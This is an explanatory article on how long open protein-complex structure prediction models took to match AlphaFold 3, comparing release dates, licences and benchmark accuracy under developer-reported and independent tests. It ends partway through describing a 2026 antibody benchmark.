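# How long open models took to match AlphaFold 3

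## AlphaFold 3, its restricted release, and how the lag is counted

AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, was published in May 2024. According to their developers, open models matched it about four to eight months later, but by stricter tests they took about two years.

AlphaFold 3 (AF3) was developed by Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into definite shapes, and much of what they do depends on what they bind, whether other proteins, DNA, RNA, or small molecules called ligands, which include many drugs. Determining one structure in the laboratory can take as long as a doctorate. AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, predicted the shapes of proteins from their sequences. DeepMind published its code and its weights (the numbers a model learns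 in training, without which the code cannot predict anything), and other groups adapted it to uses that DeepMind had not built it for. AF3 also predicts the structures of complexes containing many kinds of molecule. Its paper was published without code or weights, so anyone who wanted an equivalent to run or modify had to build one.

### What AlphaFold 3 does

AF3 takes as input the sequences of the proteins, DNA and RNA in a complex, any chemical modifications, and the formula of each ligand as a line of text. It returns 3D coordinates for the atoms of the whole complex, with estimates of its own error. Biologists call such a program a co-folding model because it predicts the structure of several molecules together.

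*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software predicts a structure. It first searches databases for sequences related to the input chains and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. Positions that changed together over evolution are often neighbours in the folded structure. AF3 relies on alignments less than AlphaFold 2 did and processes them with only four network blocks, but its predictions are still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. The pairformer, a stack of 48 blocks, then refines a table with one entry for every pair of units in the complex. A unit is usually an amino acid or a nucleotide, or a single atom in a ligand. Finally, a diffusion module uses the table to produce a sharply defined structure, starting from atoms in random positions and removing the noise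 step by step.

Because the starting noise is random, each run can give a different structure. Another module in AF3 estimates how accurate each candidate is, and the software reports the highest-ranked one. In most tests, Abramson and colleagues drew five structures from each of five random starting points, or seeds, and graded only the top-ranked of the 25. A published accuracy figure therefore depends on how good the candidates are, how many there are, and how well the model ranks them, and two models can differ in any of these.

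### The accuracy measures

Ligand predictions are usually scored by their success rate, the share of ligands predicted to within 2 ångströms (Å) of their true position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The scorer superimposes the predicted binding pocket on the experimental one, measures how far each ligand atom lies from its true position, and takes the root mean square of those distances (RMSD). If three atoms of a four-atom ligand are 1 Å out of place and the fourth is 3 Å out, the RMSD is √((1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4), or 1.7 Å, and the prediction succeeds. If the fourth atom is 4 Å out, the RMSD is 2.2 Å and the prediction fails. Errors in the protein outside the pocket do not affect the success rate.

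DockQ scores a predicted interface between two proteins from 0 to 1. It averages the share of true contacts that the prediction reproduces with two terms that shrink as the interface, and the smaller partner as a whole, get farther from their true positions. A score above 0.23 counts as a success, which is lenient. A prediction that recovers 30% of the contacts, with the interface 3 Å off and the smaller partner 8.5 Å off, passes with a score of (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3, or 0.33. Abramson and colleagues show an AF3 prediction of an antibody bound to a fragment of the protein mesothelin that scores 0.85. The DockQ success rate is the share of interfaces that score above 0.23, so it does not distinguish a rough fit from a nearly exact one.

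LDDT compares distances between nearby atoms in the prediction with the same distances in the experimental structure, and gives credit at four tolerances: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If two atoms are 10 Å apart in the experimental structure and 11.5 Å apart in the prediction, the 1.5 Å error is within two of the four tolerances, so that distance earns half credit. The score is the average over all such distances, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and has no pass mark. A variant, interface LDDT, counts only distances between atoms in different chains. Abramson and colleagues used it for proteins bound to DNA or RNA.

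### The published results

Later developers most often tried to match AF3's result on PoseBusters, a public test set of protein–ligand structures. Abramson and colleagues used its first version, which contains 428 complexes added in 2021 or later to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. AF3 placed 76% of the ligands successfully. *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024) gives 52% for the best earlier software. The comparison if anything favored the older docking programs, which received information from the solved structure of the complex, while AF3 started from sequence and formula alone.

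With 428 complexes, the 76% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, and one point is about four ligands. A rival at 74% or 77% is therefore hard to distinguish from AF3 on this test alone. Abramson and colleagues also left in proteins that resemble ones in the training data, so the 76% is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar proteins. Even after they penalised candidates with the wrong handedness, 4.4% of the predictions still had a mirror-image error somewhere in the molecule.

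The 76% came from a second AF3 model with an earlier training cut-off than the standard one. Abramson and colleagues trained the standard model only on structures released by 30 September 2021, and some PoseBusters structures had been released by then. So they trained another model, identical in design, with a cut-off of 30 September 2019, and tested that one. (One sentence in the methods gives 2021 for the second model as well, but the other passages on the test all give 2019.) Running the standard model on PoseBusters tests it partly on structures that were available for its training, so the result is not comparable with the published one.

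For most other categories, Abramson and colleagues drew on 8,856 complexes that entered the PDB between May 2022 and January 2023. For proteins, they filtered out chains and interfaces too similar to the training data. AF3 beat AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, DeepMind's previous model for protein complexes, on protein-protein interfaces overall and by a wide margin on antibodies. Kahn reports that AF3 predicts 62% of "protein to protein interactions" accurately, more than double its predecessor's rate. The doubling most likely refers to antibodies bound to their targets, since Abramson and colleagues describe a marked jump there.

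The antibody result also took far more computation. Both models ran from 1,000 seeds per target instead of five, on a sample of 71 complexes that fall into 65 groups of similar interfaces. AF3 generates five structures per seed, so it produced 5,000 candidates per target. Accuracy on antibodies was still rising at 1,000 seeds, an effect that Abramson and colleagues did not generally find for other molecules. A laboratory that runs five seeds can expect a lower score.

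Kahn's figures for DNA, 65% for AF3 against 28% for the next best system, are mean scores out of 100. Abramson and colleagues scored these complexes by average interface LDDT, so the 65% does not mean that AF3 gets 65% of DNA interactions right. On only ten targets of RNA alone from the 2022 round of CASP, the field's blind prediction contest, AF3 did better on average than the best automated entry but worse than the best entry that used human experts.

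### A paper without code

Google DeepMind had already previewed the model on 31 October 2023 in *A glimpse of the next generation of AlphaFold*. According to the announcement, the model handled nearly all the molecule types in the PDB and outperformed the best docking methods without needing a solved protein structure, and Isomorphic Labs was already applying it to drug design. The announcement reported results but did not describe the method.

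*Nature* published the AF3 paper on 8 May 2024 with detailed pseudocode, which describes the algorithms step by step but cannot be run on a computer. Users could get predictions from the AlphaFold Server, a free website whose terms excluded commercial work. At launch, it accepted ten jobs a day from each user. Users could choose ligands only from a fixed list of biological molecules, so chemists could not try new compounds. Meanwhile, Isomorphic Labs was using the full model on its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

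Within days, ten structural and computational biologists had written to *Nature*. Their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), objected that nobody outside the companies could check the paper's claims at scale, or test its claims about drug-like molecules at all. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The ten also complained that turning the pseudocode into working software of similar accuracy would take "months of effort", which was a fair forecast. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May, and that the server's quota had risen to 20 jobs a day.

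The journal and the company gave different reasons. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal weighs many factors, including biosecurity, when it allows authors to withhold code. A later editorial argued that journals should work with private companies so that their research goes through peer review. DeepMind said, in a *Nature* news report that Human Progress quotes, that a web server struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests. Biosecurity looks like the weaker explanation, because John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work at DeepMind, told reporters at the launch that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk, though he was speaking of a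 release through the server.

The company soon gave way in part. By 16 May, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, members of the AF3 team had promised on X to release the model and its weights for academic use within six months. They met that deadline. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold v3.0.2* release notes date the first version of the code to 11 November 2024, 6.1 months after the paper. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) recorded the release in *Nature* two weeks later.

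Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's inference code, which runs a trained model, but not the training code, which would let others produce a new model from data. Applicants must request the weights separately through a form, and Google grants or refuses access at its sole discretion. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, only non-commercial organisations such as universities, research institutes and government bodies qualify. They may not share the weights outside the organisation or use AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a similar model, and each copy of the weights carries an identifier that ties it to the application.

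The code was released under a Creative Commons licence that ruled out commercial use. The repository page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, now gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows it, but a company gains little from that without the weights, whose terms still prohibit commercial use. The server remains open for non-commercial work and still offers a narrower set of ligands than the downloadable version. Google has updated the software twice without releasing a new model, so other developers have still been trying to match the original. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere, so a successor from the same group is unlikely.

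### Counting the lag

The lag is the time from the start date to the release date of a qualifying model. Most disagreement about how quickly others caught up comes from three choices about those two dates.

The lag depends partly on which event starts the count. Counting from the October 2023 preview instead of the paper adds 6.3 months to every figure, so four to eight months becomes ten to fourteen, and 21 months becomes about 27. The earlier date is better for measuring how long the two companies had the capability to themselves, since Isomorphic Labs was already using the model by then. The paper's publication date, 8 May 2024, is better for measuring how long copying took, because outsiders had no description to copy until that day. The lags given from here on run from publication.

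Then there is the degree of openness. AF3 itself has reached only the lower two of these four:

| Degree of openness | What it allows | When AF3 reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web server | Non-commercial predictions, with a daily quota and a fixed list of ligands | 8 May 2024 |
| Academic weights | Unlimited runs on one's own computers, with any ligand, for non-commercial research | 11 November 2024, on request |
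| Commercial weights | The same for companies | Not offered |
| Training code and data | Retraining with a different cut-off, a changed design or private data | Code not offered; the source data are public |

The lag therefore depends on the user. A cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins had no lag at all. A university group that wanted to screen thousands of new compounds could have received AF3 itself after six months, so an open reproduction (a model that others built on AF3's published method, with weights free to download) could have saved it at most that long. Drug companies other than Isomorphic Labs and its partners could not get AF3 by waiting, so their lag depends entirely on when someone else released a model of the same quality under a licence that permits commercial use. The last row matters most to people who study or improve such models. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia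 University, whose group began rebuilding AF3 from the pseudocode within weeks, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that an independent reproduction would let researchers train new variants, possibly on private data.

The lag depends more on the standard of accuracy than on any other choice. The loosest standard accepts a developer's own report of a score close to AF3's, typically the 76% on PoseBusters. A stricter one requires people with no stake in either model to run both on the same new structures. That comparison can still be unfair, because a model with a later training cut-off may have trained on some of the test structures, and a model that generates 5,000 candidates has an advantage over one that generates 25. The strictest standard requires the models to have the same training cut-off, a similar size and the same number of candidates per target. The first report of an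 open model beating AF3 under these conditions came in February 2026, 21 months after the AF3 paper.

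## What the developers of the open models reported

By developers' own claims, open models caught up with AF3 in less than four months. Between August 2024 and February 2026, five groups made six releases and compared each with AF3. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences in the table both let companies use and modify the software.

| Model | Developer | Release | Lag in months | Licence for the weights | Training code |
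| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | 30 August 2024 | 3.7 | Non-commercial | No |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 9 September 2024 | 4.0 | Non-commercial at first, now Apache 2.0 | No |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | 20 November 2024 | 6.4 | MIT | Yes |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (report) | 8 | Now Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 17 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
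| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | 5 February 2026 | 20.9 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

### Matching a published number

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, built HelixFold3 from the AF3 paper and its own earlier structure predictors. In *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offered the weights and inference code for non-commercial use, and a December revision of the report kept that restriction. The revision also includes results, among them the best score on RNA, from HelixFold3.1, a newer version that outsiders could use on Baidu's web server but not download.

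In their abstract, Liu and colleagues describe HelixFold3's accuracy as "comparable to AlphaFold3" for ligands, nucleic acids and proteins, but their results are more uneven. On 186 protein complexes that entered the PDB in 2022, HelixFold3 outperformed AlphaFold-Multimer, but they write that "a gap remains" between it and AF3. They report that HelixFold3 outperformed AF3 on antibodies bound to their targets. In their conclusion, they write only that its accuracy "is approaching" AF3's.

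The AF3 paper has no scores for either of those sets, so Baidu's team must have obtained its own AF3 predictions, at first presumably from the AlphaFold Server. For proteins bound to DNA or RNA, the team copied AF3's scores from the paper, and concedes that this makes the comparison "not entirely fair". A model tested on harder complexes will score lower even if it is just as good. The team also collected 41 recent structures each of RNA alone and DNA alone, but compared HelixFold3 only with older programs on them.

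Some of the structures used to test HelixFold3 on ligands were also in its training data, because it trained on structures released before 30 September 2021 and PoseBusters includes complexes from that year. AF3's published 76% came from a model whose training data stopped two years earlier. To account for the overlap, Liu and colleagues recalculated HelixFold3's success rate on 290 complexes that did not overlap with its training data, and found it only 2% lower.

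If that means two percentage points, and the 290 complexes come from the full set of 428, the other 138 must have scored about six points higher. Groups of this size can easily differ that much by chance. So the check shows that overlap did not inflate the score much, though it may have raised it slightly. The check also appears to remove only structures that were in the training data and keep new structures of familiar proteins.

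Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 ten days after HelixFold3. The company's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AF3. The AF3 figure is the published one. The company cannot have run AF3 on this test itself, because the server accepted only a fixed list of ligands and Google had not yet released the weights. No other test in the announcement includes AF3. The Decoder reports a success rate of 75.1% for Chai-1 on interfaces between proteins, but the developers compared it with AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, which scored 67.7%.

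Chai-1's one-point lead over AF3 on PoseBusters is well within the sampling error. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n targets is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.021 for p = 0.76 and n = 428. A 95% interval extends about twice that far, or four percentage points, in each direction. AF3's interval runs from 72% to 80% and Chai-1's from 73% to 81%.

Comparing the two intervals is a little too cautious, because both models were tested on the same complexes and an easy set would raise both scores. A sharper test counts only the ligands that one model placed correctly and the other did not. In the case most favourable to Chai-1, its one-point lead means it correctly placed every ligand that AF3 did, plus four more. But if two equally good models disagreed on four ligands, one of them would be right on all four about one time in eight. The models probably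 disagreed on many more, which makes a lead of four even weaker evidence. The result does support the claim that Chai-1 was not far below AF3 on PoseBusters.

Chai Discovery loosened Chai-1's licence after releasing the model. The announcement is dated 9 September 2024 but now offers the weights and inference code under Apache 2.0. A user called boboviz pasted the original text into a message board the next day, and that copy offers them "for non-commercial use". The preprint, *Chai-1* (2024), stated the same restriction in October. Companies could use Chai-1 for drug discovery from the start, but only through Chai Discovery's website. They had to wait at least five months after the AF3 paper for weights they could run themselves, rather than the four months implied by the announcement's date and current licence.

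### From Chai-1 to AlphaFold 3 itself

Boltz-1 was the first of these models that a company could both run and retrain. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) released its weights, training and inference code, and datasets under the MIT licence. In *Boltz-1*, they described Chai-1 as still under an "exclusive commercial license", and Boltz-1 as the first fully commercially accessible open-source model to reach AF3's reported accuracy.

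Boltz-1's developers had not run AF3. Google had released the code only nine days before they posted their preprint, and they had requested the weights but not received them. They compared Boltz-1 only with Chai-1, on 520 recent PDB structures and 72 targets from CASP15, the 2022 round of the prediction contest. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* states that Boltz-1 matches Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3".

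That inference is weak because Chai Discovery's evidence came from PoseBusters, while the MIT team used different structures. Small gaps between models can also add up. A model four points below Chai-1 could be eight points below AF3 if Chai-1 is itself four points below AF3.

Such comparisons can vary widely with the test set. On CASP15, Boltz-1 reached an LDDT of 65% at the interfaces between proteins and ligands, against 40% for Chai-1, but the two were about level on the larger set. Wohlwend and colleagues caution that CASP15 has only 15 targets with ligands.

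The first release also lacked the module that ranks a model's candidates, which was still in training, so a user with five Boltz-1 predictions could not have known which to trust. The MIT team generated five structures per target with each model and scored the best of the five, which can be identified only by comparison with the correct structure. The team used this rule for both Boltz-1 and Chai-1, so it did not obviously favour either model, but it hid any difference in how well they rank candidates. In a later test of the finished module, the ligand success rate was 57.5% for the best of five and 54.1% for the structure that Boltz-1 ranked first.

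By May 2025, a year after the AF3 paper, the MIT team had run AF3 as well. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared AF3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on 66 CASP15 targets and 541 structures that entered the PDB after 13 January 2023. The team chose the 541 structures to have proteins unlike those in any earlier structure. It excluded complexes that any of the models failed to process, including some of the largest.

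This comparison came close to matched conditions. Boltz-1 has the same training cut-off as AF3 and largely follows its design. Each model produced five candidates from the same alignments, and the team reported both the best candidate and the top-ranked one. AF3 had a slightly higher average LDDT, which the team attributes to extra training data for RNA and DNA. It also had a slightly higher DockQ success rate on protein interfaces than Boltz-1 and Chai-1. On ligands, AF3 and Boltz-1 were slightly ahead of Chai-1. All the differences on protein interfaces and ligands were within the confidence intervals.

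Boltz-1 roughly matched AF3 but did not beat it, though the intervals are wide enough that the two could still differ. Boltz-1's DockQ success rate on the recent structures was about 63%. If all 541 structures contained an interface between proteins, that rate would be uncertain by four points either way. Many do not, so the actual margin of error is wider.

The models differed more clearly in how often their structures were physically possible. The MIT team checked the top-ranked predictions for strained bonds, wrong handedness and colliding atoms, which can make a structure unusable to a chemist even if it scores well on the accuracy measures. About 58% of AF3's predictions passed every check, compared with 43% of Boltz-1's and 27% of Chai-1's.

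To fix this, the team built Boltz-1x, which runs the same network but corrects the structure as it forms. At each denoising step, the software nudges the atoms to reduce a penalty for physical errors, and at every third step it favours the best of several parallel candidates. With this method, 97% of predictions passed the checks, at similar accuracy. The high pass rate is expected because the penalty targets much the same errors as the checks, but the method did fix a fault that AF3 shares.

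### Protenix and OpenFold3

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published the first code for Protenix in late 2024 and a technical report in January 2025. The report, *Protenix - Advancing Structure Prediction Through a Comprehensive AlphaFold3 Reproduction*, claims state-of-the-art accuracy on ligands, proteins and nucleic acids. Its tests include RNA targets from CASP15, PDB structures with little resemblance to the training data, and the second version of PoseBusters, which has 308 complexes instead of 428. The smaller set raises the sampling error on a success rate like AF3's to nearly five percentage points. On 16 January 2025, ByteDance also released the software that prepares the training data, so outsiders could retrain the model.

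AlQuraishi's group at Columbia, part of the OpenFold Consortium of universities and companies, took longer. The consortium released OpenFold3-preview in October 2025, 17 months after AF3, and reported that the model performed somewhat below AF3. Baidu had made a stronger claim for its own model after four months, which suggests that developers meant different things by "comparable".

The *OF3p2 technical report* describes the consortium's second preview as "near AF3 parity" and as the only reproduction that others can in practice train from scratch, because the release includes every dataset needed. The MIT and ByteDance teams had also released training code and data, so the claim presumably depends on how complete their releases are.

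ByteDance made the strongest claim of the six. On the *Protenix* project page, it calls Protenix-v1 the first fully open model to outperform AF3 with the same training cut-off, model scale and inference budget (the number of candidates per target). Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, the same number as version 0.5.0 from May 2025, so any improvement over that version did not come from a larger network.

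Unlike the older model, the new one accepts known structures of related proteins as templates, as well as alignments of related RNA sequences. ByteDance also changed the training. Apheris, a company that offers software for running such models, says the changes bring Protenix closer to AF3's inputs and training data. ByteDance also released a second version for practical work, trained on structures up to June 2025. It recommends the version with the 2021 cut-off for comparisons.

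Apheris relays these results from ByteDance's technical report. They are success rates in per cent, except for RNA alone, where the score is LDDT:

| Type of complex | Protenix-v1 | AF3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antibody and target | 52.3 | 48.8 |
| Protein and protein | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Protein and RNA | 68.5 | 65.2 |
| Protein and ligand | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Protein and DNA | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| RNA alone | 65.5 | 61.4 |

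Protenix-v1 leads in four of the table's six rows and is level with AF3 on ligands. The widest gap, nearly seven points on proteins bound to DNA, favours AF3. The count of wins is weak evidence that Protenix-v1 is better, because if the two models were equally good, it would still win at least four of six independent tests about one time in three.

The antibody lead matters most for drug design, but it is uncertain. Apheris labels the results as coming from FoldBench, a public benchmark, but in its text attributes them to larger test sets that ByteDance assembled. Even if they came from the larger antibody set, which has 498 complexes in 359 groups of similar ones, each rate would be uncertain by about five points, more than the 3.6-point lead. The table is better evidence of rough parity with AF3, with a likely weakness on DNA, than of a general win.

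ByteDance also reports that accuracy on antibodies rises by about the same amount each time the number of candidates doubles, from several up to hundreds. Abramson and colleagues had found a similar effect in AF3.

### How far to trust a developer's own comparison

Anyone can download a model and check its date, its licence and whether it includes training code. Accuracy claims are harder to check, and scores from different reports are hard to combine. AF3 placed 76% of ligands correctly on PoseBusters but had a success rate of only 62.6% in ByteDance's comparison. The success criteria may differ as well as the complexes, but the 13-point gap between AF3's own scores is far larger than most of the reported gaps between models. An AF3 score copied from another report is useful only if the new model is tested on the same complexes under the same scoring rules.

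Running both models on the same targets solves that problem. A tie in such a test can rule out a large gap, but it cannot show that the models are equally accurate. Measuring a success rate near 76% to within two percentage points either way would require about 1,750 complexes, four times as many as PoseBusters has.

Developers also choose the test sets, the settings for the rival model and the results that go into the abstract. Baidu's abstract left out the gap on protein complexes that its report describes. The MIT team did the most to let others check its work, publishing the inputs, predictions and scores for every model in its comparison. Outsiders can use those files to catch scoring errors, but not to tell how AF3 would have done on structures the team did not pick. Tamarind Bio, which runs its own benchmarks of such models, reports in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that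 many of them fell short of their developers' figures in independent tests.

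## What independent tests found

AF3 came first in most independent tests until mid-2026. Its lead was small for ordinary pairs of proteins and large for antibodies bound to their targets. Three open models with better reported scores on antibodies came out between April and July 2026, and in November a university group confirmed that two of them beat AF3 on antibodies.

AF3's licence bars companies from using it, so a company that tests a new model often copies AF3's scores from someone else's paper. Several of the comparisons below therefore use scores from the same run of AF3.

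### FoldBench

Many later papers use FoldBench, a benchmark that Sheng Xu, Siqi Sun and their colleagues published in 2025. It contains 1,522 assemblies that entered the PDB after 13 January 2023, more than a year after AF3's training cut-off, and its designers kept only targets with little resemblance to the training data. Three of its nine tasks cover single chains of protein, RNA or DNA, and the other six cover interfaces between molecules. Each model generates five structures from each of five seeds, and FoldBench scores only the top-ranked structure of the 25.

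Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SeedFold*, a report on a newer ByteDance model, list these success rates in per cent:

| Interface | Number tested | AF3 | Boltz-1 | Chai-1 | Protenix 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein and protein | 279 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Antibody and target | 172 | 47.9 | 33.5 | 23.6 | 41.0 |
| Protein and ligand | 558 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 51.2 | 62.3 |
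| Protein and RNA | 70 | 62.3 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| Protein and DNA | 330 | 79.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 |

The scores for AF3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 come from the FoldBench paper. The Protenix scores in the last column come from ByteDance's own tests of the model, which it developed.

AF3 leads in every row, but its lead of four or five points over Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on protein-protein interfaces could be chance, because each score is uncertain by about five points. The RNA results are even less conclusive, with only 70 interfaces. On ligands, DNA and antibodies, AF3's leads over those two models are too large to dismiss. AF3 predicted twice as many antibody interfaces correctly as Chai-1, though it still failed on more than half. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that only 13.4% of AF3's antibody predictions were of high quality.

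HelixFold3 did worse than its developers' report suggests. In *IntFold* (2025), the company IntelliGen AI compared its own model with HelixFold3 and others on FoldBench. Chai-1's 68.5% was the best score on protein pairs after AF3 and IntFold, so HelixFold3 cannot have exceeded it. IntFold scored 37.6% on antibodies and reportedly beat all the other open models there, which puts HelixFold3 at least ten points below AF3. Baidu had reported that HelixFold3 outperformed AF3 on antibodies. (Siqi Sun is also an author of IntFold, so FoldBench has a tie to one competitor, though not to any model in the table.)

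AF3's 64.9% on FoldBench ligands is not comparable with its 76% on PoseBusters, because FoldBench requires an RMSD below 2 Å and also an LDDT above 0.8 for the distances between ligand and protein.

The models score almost the same on single protein chains, with average LDDTs of 0.87 or 0.88 out of 1. Zhou and colleagues give AF3 0.53 for RNA alone and 0.61 for DNA alone, while *IntFold* gives it 0.61 for RNA and 0.53 for DNA. One team presumably swapped the columns. Either way, the scores are weak evidence because they come from only 14 RNA chains and 15 DNA chains.

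### Antibodies and T-cell receptors

Antibodies are hard for all these models because sequence alignments don't help much. An antibody arises within one person or animal, often against a protein from a virus, so the two have no shared evolutionary history that a model could use to infer contacts.

*Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson, 2026) tested AF3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on 110 antibody complexes newer than the training cut-off. It excluded complexes whose chains shared more than 80% of their sequence with chains in older antibody structures. Each model produced 200 structures per target from 40 seeds. The top-ranked structure had an average DockQ of 0.37 for AF3 and about 0.14 for Boltz-1 and Chai-1, well below the pass mark.

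In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR antigen recognition*, Yin, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 80 antibodies bound to proteins. They also added two kinds of complex: 41 antibodies bound to peptides (short protein fragments) and 25 T-cell receptors, the proteins with which T cells recognise infected or cancerous cells. Each model produced 100 structures from 20 seeds. AF3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 in all three groups. Its top-ranked structure was of medium or high accuracy, a stricter standard than a DockQ of 0.23, for 46% of the antibody-protein complexes and 41% of the antibody-peptide ones. On receptors, a specialised version of AlphaFold 2 from the laboratory that ran the tests did about as well as AF3.

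The comparison may slightly understate how well Boltz-1 and Chai-1 perform, because Yin and colleagues ran them without templates, which AF3 could use. But its result agrees with the larger gaps on FoldBench and in the Stockholm test by Fromm and colleagues, and templates are unlikely to explain all three results.

On the 25 receptors, with one seed per target, AF3 produced more high-accuracy structures than any of three newer open models (Protenix-v1, OpenFold3-preview and SeedFold), although SeedFold matched it at medium accuracy. A month before the test runs, ByteDance had reported that Protenix-v1 beat AF3 under matched conditions. A test this small cannot refute that claim, but it does not support extending it to receptors.

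One receptor in the study binds the side of its target instead of the usual face. Yin and colleagues generated 100 structures of it with each of five models, and only AF3 produced any accurate ones. The highest-ranked accurate structure came third, and its interface was within 1 Å of the experimental structure. AF3's top-ranked structure wrongly showed the receptor binding the usual face.

### Familiar targets and unseen ligands

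A model can place a ligand correctly by reproducing a similar complex from its training data, without learning much about how molecules bind. Familiar targets can therefore make two unequal models look alike. Suppose 70% of the ligands in a test resemble training examples, and two models each place 90% of those correctly. On the rest, one model places 50% correctly and the other 30%. Their overall rates are 78% and 72%. A test the size of PoseBusters can barely detect that gap, even though the models are 20 points apart on unfamiliar ligands.

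Chai-1 scored 77% on PoseBusters, slightly above AF3's published 76%. On FoldBench, whose designers had removed targets similar to the training data, it scored 51% to AF3's 65%. The removal may not be the only reason Chai-1 fell behind. FoldBench also has a stricter pass mark, and the AF3 model that scored 76% had an earlier training cut-off than the one tested on FoldBench.

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compared AF3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, with a conventional docking program on hundreds of ligands bound to one coronavirus protein. A reviewer described the data as independent of the training sets, which makes this a cleaner test because the models could not rely on memorised answers. The reviewer concluded that the co-folding models are powerful at predicting how a ligand sits in its pocket, but are not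 ready to replace other methods for picking which compounds will bind. The ligands were new, but the protein probably was not, since researchers had deposited many structures of it during the pandemic. Success on new ligands in a well-studied pocket is weak evidence of how the models would perform on a protein with no close relatives in the PDB.

Morehead and Cheng (2024) used PoseBench to test models including AF3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on harder cases. They found that, on new or uncommon targets, a model could get the overall structure right but the protein-ligand interactions wrong. They also found that leading co-folding models depend heavily on alignments for their accuracy. *PepPCBench is a comprehensive benchmarking framework* compares AF3 with HelixFold3, Chai-1 and two older models on 261 protein-peptide complexes, and reports strong results for AF3. Similarity to the training data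 influenced accuracy there too.

AF3 also depends on having seen similar examples in training. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes a test in which researchers replaced the amino acids that form a binding site with glycine or phenylalanine. This should disrupt binding, but AF3 still tended to put the ligand in the same place. Fromm and colleagues found that AF3 was less accurate on antibody complexes with no structural relative in the training data. The correlation was weak, at most 0.32, and AF3 got some complexes without relatives right.

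For one complex that only AF3 predicted correctly, the closest training example had a similar domain in a similar orientation but a different interface. Part of AF3's advantage may therefore come from making better use of distantly related training examples. That would still be useful to biologists, but AF3's lead would then depend on how many distant relatives of its training examples a test set contains.

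### The antibody models of 2026

ByteDance released Protenix-v2 on 8 April 2026, 23 months after the AF3 paper. ESMFold2, which builds on a language model of protein sequences, followed on 27 May (about 25 months after the paper), and OpenDDE in July (about 26 months). Companies can use the weights of all three models, which are licensed under Apache 2.0 (Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE) or MIT (ESMFold2). Each model's developers reported antibody results that matched or exceeded AF3's. ByteDance's SeedFold had already passed AF3's published FoldBench score in December 2025 by scoring 53.2%, but Yin and colleagues ran it through a website rather than from downloaded weights.

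Tamarind Bio sells access to such models, so it gains from interest in them but did not build them. It reran all three on FoldBench's 172 antibody interfaces, and each scored at least 19 points above AF3. However, it used AF3's published score of 47.9% instead of rerunning AF3 with the same inputs. Tamarind Bio does not state how many seeds it used.

It also tested them on the 110 complexes that Fromm and colleagues had assembled, where the lead mostly disappeared. AF3 scored 60.9%, OpenDDE 64.5%, ESMFold2 65.5% and Protenix-v2 58.2%. A version of OpenDDE tuned for antibodies reached 68.2%. Protenix-v2 succeeded on three fewer complexes than AF3, and the tuned model on eight more. Each rate is uncertain by about nine points, so this test cannot rank any of them above or below AF3.

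The best evidence comes from a university group that built none of the models. In *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026) combined 112 antibody complexes from FoldBench with 88 deposited since December 2024. The reported cut-off for training structures is 30 September 2021 for all the models. The researchers ran AF3 themselves and generated five structures from each of ten seeds for every model. They supplied the same alignments and templates to each model that could use them, and ranked all the predicted structures with the same formula.

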